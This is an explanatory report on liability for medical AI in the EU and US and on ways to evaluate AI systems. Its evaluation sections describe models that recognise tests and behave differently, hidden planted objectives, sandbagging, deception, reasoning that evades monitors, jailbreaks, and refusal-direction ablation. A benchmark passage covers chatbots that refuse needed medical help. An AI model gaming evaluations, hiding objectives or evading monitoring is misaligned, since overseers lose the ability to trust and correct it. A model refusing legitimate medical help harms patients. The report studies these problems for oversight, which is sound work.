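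Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient when the AI had missed it too, but about 73% did so when the AI had flagged it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. Most of the X-ray software's flags would be false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right, but a jury will hear about a case in which the flag was correct. Fear of such a case could push radiologists to order scans their patients don't need. The study's participants read short summaries and did not deliberate together, so real juries could decide differently.

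### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon make it easier for patients to claim compensation from manufacturers. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. It replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive lists software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's server or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

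Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old law covered products sold before that day, so neither law would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date. A copy of the X-ray software that the hospital bought in 2025 stays under the old rules unless the maker later modifies it substantially.

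A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, courts must also consider whether it failed to prevent that harm. The dead man's family could argue that the X-ray software is such a product. The maker would reply that it never promised to catch every collapse. A court would have to decide how much people can expect of such software, and a warning in the instructions that it misses some cases would not by itself make defective software safe.

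The family must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- If the family makes a plausible case, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. One example is a missing log that the law requires, which will matter more once the AI Act's logging duty applies to medical devices in August 2028.
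- If the software is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity, and the family does not have to explain how the model works.

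The maker can rebut each presumption, for example by showing that a sound version also misses the film. The rules build on earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the court held in 2015 that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that each patient's device was faulty. This reasoning suits software well because every hospital with the same version has an identical copy.

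The maker also remains responsible for faults that appear after sale while it controls the software, even if the first version was sound. These include faults caused by an update, by further learning or by the lack of a necessary safety update. But releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

The foundation model supplier can be liable alongside the device maker if a defect in its model made the device defective. The supplier has a defence if that defect came from the device's design or the maker's instructions. The family can claim the whole sum from either company, and neither can reduce what it owes the family because a doctor was also careless.

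Chatbots raise a harder question because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The claimant had followed the newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. The maker of a symptom chatbot might likewise argue that its advice is information, not a product. That argument seems weaker because the software composes the advice for each user, but courts have yet to decide.

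### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany has since finished too, with its parliament passing the law on 8 October and the official gazette publishing it on 27 October. Austria published a draft in October, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

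A directive generally does not bind private companies until a state puts it into national law. A Spanish patient may therefore have to rely on the older Spanish rules for now, though judges should interpret them in line with the directive where they can.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. The directive lets makers avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but states may keep existing exceptions to this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Finland and Sweden have proposed milder wording than "excessive difficulties". Their wording would make the presumptions easier to obtain and may conflict with the directive.

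The directive does not help patients who sue a hospital or doctor for negligence, or people whom an AI system has discriminated against. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made such fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure and presume causation under certain conditions (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The withdrawal became official that October (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

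*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green politicians called for a new liability law and the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act can lead to fines, but it does not itself compensate an injured person.

Recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm that occurs before a product goes on sale (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Product Liability Directive is of little help in such cases, because a maker can avoid liability by proving that it had neither sold the product nor put it into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new law to cover testing and development as well as products on sale.

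### What insurers exclude and what they ask for

Insurance helps when a liable firm cannot pay, but some insurers are limiting their cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering any use of AI, for some of its professional and management policies. A hospital that relies on a small supplier's promise to pay should therefore ask to see the supplier's policy. Doctors have separate malpractice insurance and need to check its terms too.

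Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out if a model performs worse than expected. One of its examples is a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Armilla tests the model before insuring it. Another new firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard.

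Such an insurer has a better incentive than a certifier, because it loses money if it approves a bad model. But it needs to know how often models fail and what the resulting claims cost, and there have been few claims so far. An insurer that can't estimate the risk may charge too much, or may cap its payments so low that it has little reason to test carefully. Cover for falling accuracy mainly protects the company that bought it, so a harmed patient may still have to sue.

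### Should certified developers be safe from lawsuits?

Some lawmakers have proposed safe harbours, which would protect developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. In 2025 an early version of California's bill on independent verification organisations offered certified developers a defence against personal injury claims. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers of AI products that professionals such as doctors use in their work. Developers would have to publish information about a model's design, performance and limits, and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly.

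Supporters argue that a liability shield would persuade companies to accept outside checks they can now refuse. They say it would also replace jury verdicts, which may differ for the same model, with one set of requirements known in advance. Small firms might develop useful products that they would otherwise drop for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. Under the RISE Act, doctors would receive the information they need to judge the tool and would remain responsible for using it.

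That last argument is weak for the X-ray software, because doctors often can't tell at the time whether the software is right. A published sensitivity of 90% does not help a doctor work out which collapses it has missed. The shield would shift the losses from those misses from the company to doctors and patients, even though only the company can improve the model.

A complete shield would also lose the main advantage Shavell saw in liability, that it makes use of what the firm knows. Suppose the maker learns a year after certification that its software does badly on portable films. If it can be sued, it has a reason to fix the fault at once, but if its certificate blocks every lawsuit, it may save money by waiting for the next assessment. Companies would also have more to gain from finding a lenient certifier.

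Michigan once had a similar rule for medicines. A law from the 1990s barred most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs. The state repealed it in 2023 after long-standing complaints that injured residents could not sue, although people in other states could.

A narrower rule could keep some of the benefits. A certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the patient could rebut. The presumption would cover only the version and use that the certifier examined, and would lapse if the developer hid evidence or ignored signs of a fault. Connecticut's pilot is more cautious still, since it lets companies use a verification as evidence in certain lawsuits. EU countries have less freedom to experiment, because their national laws cannot limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the new directive.

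## Testing, proving and inspecting a system's properties directly

A court deciding whether the X-ray software was defective needs evidence about the software itself, as do the certifiers, regulators and hospitals that deal with it earlier. Evaluators can run the software and observe its behavior, prove mathematically that it has certain properties, or study its internal workings. They can use the same methods on the symptom assistant, the hypothetical chatbot that tells adults how soon to see a doctor, but they will learn much less.

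| Method | What evaluators need | What they do | What they get | Guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | Use of the system | Score its outputs on chosen inputs | A score, or an example of bad behaviour | Any behaviour they find is real | They miss the input that matters, or the system acts differently in tests |
| Formal proof | The weights, and a property written as a formula | Calculate limits on every layer's output | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | The property holds for every input in a stated set | The formula leaves out what patients need |
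| Statistical certificate | A sample of cases, usually with correct answers | Calculate an upper limit on the error rate | A limit with a confidence level | The limit holds for later cases of the same kind | Later cases differ from the sample |
| Probe or ablation | The weights, and examples of the property | Look for a pattern inside the model, or remove it | A score, or a change in behaviour | None beyond the examples tested | The pattern reflects something else |

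### Testing behaviour

Behavioural evaluation, such as benchmarking, uses only a system's inputs and outputs. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make the system misbehave. Evaluators of general-purpose models also look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

Many medical benchmarks resemble written exams. *MedBench v5* (2026) warns that single questions can miss failures that appear over several turns of a consultation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) therefore has each model talk to a simulated patient and use health records and other tools. Among the ten models tested, the stronger ones had smaller clinical gaps but still did not score perfectly.

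*IatroBench* (2026) uses 60 physician-written scenarios to test what chatbots leave out. In one, a layperson needs a schedule for coming off a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. A refusal leaves that person at risk of withdrawal seizures, yet a test that counted only harmful statements would score it as safe. Apart from controls, the physician kept only scenarios that had triggered this kind of caution in at least four models during pilot tests, so a model's failure rate on IatroBench does not estimate how often it fails ordinary patients.

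Finding one dangerous reply proves that a chatbot can be unsafe, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the testers may have missed an input that would have produced one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the December 2025 announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its testers needed to find a general method of doing this rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Testers who stopped after an hour would probably have reported that the newer model was secure.

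Evaluators tend to word negative findings cautiously for this reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, thought it "unlikely" that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

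Negative results are weakest as evidence when a model might be hiding the property being tested for. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a property during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it. If a model with a hidden objective recognises every test, it is as certain to pass as a model without the objective. Passing therefore doesn't change the odds that a model has the objective.

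Tests are more informative when a model recognises only some of them. If the model fails to recognise one test in five and misbehaves in half of those, each test has a 10% chance of catching it. It would have only a 12% chance of passing 20 independent tests, so a clean record would cut the odds of a hidden objective by a factor of about eight. The value of a clean record therefore depends heavily on how often models recognise tests.

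### Models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. None of the 12 was among the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The study did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer.

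The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied a bias in which a model's own values shape its answers. Adding a sentence that told the models the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Both results could be right, since a model that has been told it is being tested has better grounds for believing so than one that only suspects it.

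A tentative experiment suggests the problem may be growing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the prompt said the task belonged to a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment used only this task, which was chosen because it seemed likely to reveal a difference.

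Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that the company says little about how the behaviour changed. A model that behaves better in tests makes the results too optimistic, but Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse if it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

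An outside evaluator once declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*).

Evaluators can notice such remarks because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This check is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers had already argued in September over whether Astra reasoned less in visible text.

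In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might get harder. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let AISI monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A model's written reasoning is still worth reading, because a plan to cheat that appears there is real evidence, but the absence of such a plan is now less reassuring.

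Behavioural testing suits the X-ray software well because the input is one film, the question never changes, and a model trained only to score films is unlikely to have learned to treat test films differently. The maker could commit fraud by programming it to do so, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. For the symptom assistant, testing can show that a particular dangerous reply occurs and estimate how often it occurs in the kinds of conversation sampled. If the assistant recognises simulated patients by their tidy sentences and answers them differently, that estimate could be wrong for real patients.

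### Proving that small changes do not matter

Suppose the X-ray software flags a film *x* when its score *f*(*x*) is at least *t*. A tester wants to know whether faint noise could remove the flag. If the film has a million pixels, and each can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3 to the power of one million versions to try. A formal verifier instead tries to prove the following statement about all of them at once:

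For every film *x*′ in which no pixel differs from the same pixel in *x* by more than ε, *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*.

The verifier works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest values each unit can take. For example, a toy network might receive two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.4, each of which may change by up to 0.1. One unit doubles the first pixel and subtracts the second. The other adds the two pixels and subtracts 0.8. Each unit replaces a negative result with zero. The score is the first unit's output minus the second's, and the network flags the film if the score is at least 0.15.

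The first pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. The first unit is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the second is at most 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the score is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. This lower bound is too low to prove that the flag stays.

The bound is too loose because it uses a first pixel of 0.5 for one unit and 0.7 for the other, and the pixel cannot have both values at once. The verifier can fix this by splitting the pixel's range at 0.6. If the first pixel is between 0.5 and 0.6, the score is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If it is between 0.6 and 0.7, the score is at least 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Both are above 0.15, so no allowed change removes the flag.

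Real networks may need an enormous number of splits. Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. A verifier can therefore run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. Tools that calculate bounds, as in the toy example, have since been used on much larger networks. By 2022 the annual competition for these tools included image classifiers with millions of parameters, one of them with about 138 million, although proofs for the largest are practical only when the allowed changes are very restricted.

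Randomised smoothing works for bigger models. The tester adds random noise to many copies of an image, takes the model's most common answer, and calculates how far the image could change without altering that answer. The result holds with high probability, and only for this voting version of the model. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify correct answers for 71% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The permitted change was tiny, about 0.13% of the brightness range for each pixel value if spread evenly over the image.

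A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Software could satisfy a rule that small changes to a film must not alter the output by never flagging anything, or by missing the same collapsed lung under every kind of noise. The statement above also concerns only one film, so proving it for 500 test films does not prove it for the next patient's.

The maker of the X-ray software could still use a verifier to try to prove, for each test film showing a collapsed lung, that changing the exposure by up to 10% never removes the flag. This would be more thorough than trying a few exposures, and a counterexample would identify the film and exposure that caused the failure. The verifier would not detect that a model had learned to look for chest drains.

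Proving properties of the symptom assistant is difficult because of its size and because there is no good measure of a small change to a sentence. Changing "I can breathe" to "I can't breathe" adds two characters and should change the advice completely, but a patient could describe the same headache in thousands of ways that should all lead to the same advice. Proofs are more promising for the ordinary code around a language model. In UpDoc, the insulin app, fixed rules limit each change of dose, and it should be feasible to prove that no conversation can produce a change above the doctor's limit.

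### Certificates based on samples

Statistical certificates give a limit on how often a system fails, rather than a guarantee for every input. Levy and Perl propose that a regulator first decide what failure rate is acceptable and what range of variation a system must withstand. Testers would then check whether the system complies using two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which only require being able to run it.

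RoMA takes one input that the system classifies correctly and makes many random variations of it. For each variation, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, or can be transformed to follow one, the tester uses the curve to calculate the chance that a variation causes an error. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs and averages the results.

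Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error. For *n* independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of the true average by more than *m* is at most exp(−2*nm*²). To be 99% confident that the shortfall is at most one percentage point, the tester needs about 23,000 inputs.

The curve lets RoMA estimate failures that are too rare to appear in the sample, if the curve is still accurate at its far end. On the 300-neuron aircraft networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. But that agreement is little evidence of accuracy for much rarer failures. Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with an automatic braking system that may fail once in a billion hours. A margin of one in a billion would require more than two quintillion inputs under Hoeffding's inequality. They present the braking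 example as a proof of concept, without measurements from a real car.

When researchers tested the method on sentences with random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not apply in those cases. In an exhaustive check, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values.

The larger problem for the X-ray software is that gRoMA starts only from films the software classifies correctly. Software that caught 60% of collapsed lungs could earn an excellent certificate if it caught the same 60% under every kind of noise.

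Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, certify error rates instead. They gave five open-weight models questions about medical images to determine which answers a hospital could accept without review. Using questions with known answers, they tested 100 thresholds for the models' confidence scores, calculated an upper limit on the error rate among answers scoring above each one, and kept the lowest threshold whose limit was acceptable. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that lets through too many errors.

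On SLAKE, a set of questions about scans and X-rays, the best certificate for the five models together covered only 11.5% of answers, even with an allowed error rate of 20%. For each of the three most accurate models alone, it covered about half. Using 500 of 1,000 labelled questions to train a better confidence score, and the other 500 to certify it, raised the five-model coverage for that type of score from 6.8% to 37.6%. No method could certify any answers at an error rate of 5%.

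These guarantees hold only if the test cases and later cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A new scanner or a different mix of patients breaks this condition. Counting related answers as independent can also break it. Five models answered each SLAKE question, and several of them tended to get the same hard questions wrong. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated the five answers as independent, one method seemed to certify 26.9% of answers instead of the valid 6.0%, and its actual error rate exceeded the 20% limit.

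An overall guarantee can also hide failures in one type of decision. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, certified when a compressed model could stand in for the full version in deciding whether to accept or reject information extracted from medical notes. The target was at most 5% disagreement, and every model met it overall, but among one model's rejections it was 17.4%. Separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections fixed this, partly by sending all of some models' rejections to the full version. The certificate covers only agreement, so if the full model is wrong, the compressed one may repeat the error.

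A hospital could use its own labelled films to certify a limit on the share of collapsed lungs that the X-ray software misses, and would need to repeat the test after buying a new scanner. The symptom assistant's replies are harder to certify because replies within a conversation depend on one another. The tester would have to count each conversation as one case, or each patient if people return, which makes the sample much smaller. The certificate would also lapse when the supplier changed the underlying model.

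### Looking inside a model

As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Evaluators with white-box access, meaning access to the weights and activations, can look for patterns in the activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a layer's activations into a score for some property.

Heidari and colleagues built one for test awareness. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair, they subtracted the activations *a*⁻ for the evaluator prompt from the activations *a*⁺ for the user prompt, and then averaged the differences:

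*v* = (1/16) × Σ(*a*⁺ − *a*⁻)

Dividing *v* by its length gives a direction *u*. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the probe's score is the dot product *a* · *u*, which multiplies matching entries and adds the products. A low score suggests that the model represents the prompt as a test.

In all six open-weight models examined, the probe separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At some other layers it did worse than guessing. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no mention of being tested, so a probe can detect something that the text does not reveal. But benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in style, so the probe may have partly measured style.

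A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Ablation tests whether the model uses it by removing a part of the model or a pattern in its activations. To remove the direction of a unit vector *u* from an activation vector *a*, the evaluator replaces *a* with *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u* and runs the model again. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the activations of each of 13 open chat models largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. This was strong evidence that the models relied on that direction to refuse.

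Evaluators can also steer a model by pushing its activations along a direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then steered it to behave during tests as it did with real users. That could make behavioural tests more trustworthy, but strong steering can also damage a model. One model that Heidari and colleagues steered began to return empty answers.

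### Probes for deception

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained a probe on simple examples in which they had told the model to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading from a manager or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

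Most flags would still be false alarms if deception were rare. For example, if 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, only about one flag in 11 would be correct. The researchers considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

Later work found larger gaps. In November 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. The three detection methods they tested, including a probe, consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. Inspecting a model's internals would be most useful for detecting those lies.

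Confidence probes have a similar weakness in medicine. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced medical images with unrelated photographs and looked at the answers that stayed the same, because an unchanged answer suggests that the model had not used the image. On the benchmark they examined, none of the four trained probes was less confident about those answers.

### Searching for a planted objective

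Audit teams have also used these tools to search for an objective that researchers had planted in a model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model on documents describing 52 invented flaws in the automated grader used to train chatbots. One was that the grader gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, as if it had a general aim of getting high scores from the grader.

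Four teams that did not know the objective then examined the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective by inspecting the model's internals, trying unusual prompts and searching the training data. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it.

Seth and Sankarapu present this contest as a success for tools that inspect a model's internals, but the winning teams also had the training data, so the contest cannot show how much the tools contributed. The fourth team did not find the model's hidden objective, which shows that a clean audit can be weak evidence that a model has none.

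Another contest, whose results AISI published in December 2025, was less encouraging. It tested ten ways to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, some of which were sandbagging, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Briefly training the models on a correct example did bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which made them look as if they were.

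An evaluator with access to the X-ray model's weights could train a probe to detect chest drains from the model's activations, remove the direction the probe finds, and check whether the model then misses more collapsed lungs. If it does, the model was probably relying on drains. Comparing sensitivity on films with and without drains would be simpler, so inspection is most useful for shortcuts that nobody has thought to test. Hospitals rarely have this access, but under the EU's AI Act a notified body will be able to demand it as a last resort.

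For the symptom assistant, a probe could help choose which conversations a nurse should review, such as those the model seems to treat as tests. A deception probe would be less useful because most dangerous medical advice is likely to come from mistakes. For example, a model is not lying when it recommends a drug that it wrongly represents internally as safe in pregnancy.

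## Safety cases and the gap between required claims and available evidence

Test results and probes are evidence about a model itself, while a certificate or an FDA clearance is mainly evidence of how carefully other people built and checked it. How useful each is to a hospital depends on the claim. The table compares three claims about the X-ray software with one about the general-purpose model behind the symptom assistant.

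| | The X-ray software is accurate at this hospital | It stays accurate after an update | Patients do better with it | The general-purpose model has no hidden tendency to act differently when unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | A documented test plan, with a pass mark the maker chooses | Version control and retesting | A list of foreseeable harms | Rules for managing risk, but no agreed test |
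| Certification | Evidence about the maker's procedures | Yearly checks that the maker follows them | Very little | An outside opinion, based on what the developer shows |
| Regulatory review | Results from other hospitals' patients | Limits on what the maker may change | Occasionally a trial | No established method |
| Liability | A reason not to inflate the figure | A reason to fix faults that somebody finds | Damages for a patient who can prove a fault | Little until harm occurs and somebody traces it |
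| Direct evaluation | A local test, accurate to about five points with 139 collapsed lungs | The same test on the new version | Nothing from accuracy tests; a randomised trial is needed | Strong evidence if the model misbehaves, weak evidence if it does not |

A hospital depends on other people's results to judge the software's accuracy until it has run the software on its own films. After that, a certificate adds little to what the hospital knows about accuracy.

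Institutions contribute most to the claim about updates. Nobody can test a version that does not exist yet, so the hospital needs a contract, a change control plan or a legal duty to ensure someone tests it later. Institutions contribute least to the claim about patients' health, because few authorised devices have had an outcome trial.

The other three claims all depend on the claim about hidden behaviour. Testers could settle those three with enough money and patients, but no existing test could settle the claim about hidden behaviour. A certifier, regulator or judge would have to ask for test results, and a model with such behaviour might pass the tests.

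### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly ask for assurance of this kind anyway. They examined 21 laws, codes and guidelines on AI and compared the model access each one assumes with the access outside checkers usually get. They call the difference the audit gap.

They rank access on five levels. At the lowest, a checker can only use the model, and at the next, the checker can also read the developer's documents. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal activity, and white-box access adds the full weights and training data. The top level is inspection by a state with legal powers. A green rating means outside checkers already have enough access, amber means controlled access could close the gap, and red means checkers lack the necessary access at scale.

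Sixteen of the 21 entries are amber and three are red. The red ones are the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53 on frontier models, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, is partly green because it is mostly limited to properties that outsiders can test. A United Nations resolution has no rating.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for setting limits on bias, measuring robustness to specified changes in the input, and proving that a model has some ability. They do not accept them as proof that a model has no hidden objective, since the model could be hiding it. Their view on bias may be too generous, because *Value Leakage* suggests that a model that recognises a bias test could appear less biased than it is.

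The ratings are unreliable. SB 53, South Korea's AI law and the AI Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models all have the same access code, but SB 53 is rated red and the other two amber. The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy has no access code and is still rated amber. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They say SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

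The ratings are also based on the outside access provided under the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025. They therefore leave out notified bodies' future power to demand a trained model and the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to outside evaluators. That promised access could narrow the gap if it includes the models' weights.

A more basic objection is that many of these laws do not require proof. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A developer can do both without showing that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that regulators may have chosen to require documented effort because proof is unattainable, but think some laws still imply more than such documents can support. Both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company, and propose more use of interpretability tools, which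 examine a model's internals.

These objections do not undermine their central argument, because it does not depend on the ratings. If a law did require evidence that a model had no hidden objective, clean test results would not be enough.

### Behavioural tests or interpretability?

Defenders of behavioural tests say the tests give limits on risk that regulators can act on, as they do in aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu reply that aircraft and medical devices fail in ways engineers understand fairly well, within bounds set by physics or chemistry. This reply does not work for all medical AI. Physics puts no useful bound on an X-ray model's mistakes, yet regulators reasonably accept its test results because it is unlikely to behave differently in tests than in use.

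For general-purpose models, the better defence of relying on tests is that regulators rarely need certainty, and a clean test record can still lower the estimated probability that a model has a hidden objective. But nobody knows how often a particular model recognises that it is being tested, so the size of that reduction is largely a guess.

Interpretability is difficult partly because a network can represent more features than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, tools that try to separate these overlapping features, would solve this. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and it gave research on them lower priority. A developer could also train a model to score well on a probe without changing the behaviour that matters.

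Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining three kinds of evidence. A probe must predict the property with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Activation patching, which swaps part of a model's internal activity for activity from another input, must show that the part affects the behaviour. A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the pattern appeared during that training. An outside verifier would repeat all three in a secure computing environment and publish the results, including any failures.

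The pilot would not close the gap that they describe. It covers only claims that a verifier can test on known examples, such as that a model refuses detailed requests for help with bioweapons. It cannot test for a hidden objective that nobody has thought of, because there are no known examples of one. They also say that the full procedure is not yet practical for the largest models. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

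### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It can use test results alongside contracts, audits and maintenance records. It has four parts:

- A claim states what is supposed to be true.
- Evidence is a result or record that somebody can check.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
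- A rebuttal, often called a defeater, is a reason why the argument might fail.

Writers of safety cases often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one published outline for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Similarly, if software flagged 216 of 240 collapsed lungs in last year's patients, that result supports a claim about next year's patients only if someone argues that the two groups will be similar.

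Suppose the hospital wants to show that delays from the X-ray software's misses will cause no more than two deaths per 100,000 emergency patients. It X-rays about 6,000 of these patients a year, so that rate would mean about one death every eight years, and checking the claim by counting deaths would take far too long. A safety case can break the claim into parts that are easier to check, as in this invented example.

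| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Rebuttal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses at most 14% of collapsed lungs here | Future films will resemble the hospital's recent ones | It flagged 216 of 240 collapses on stored films, so it probably misses between 6% and 14% | Only 24 of the collapses were on portable films, and the hospital has since replaced a machine | Partly answered: with its flags hidden from staff, the software caught 27 of 30 new cases |
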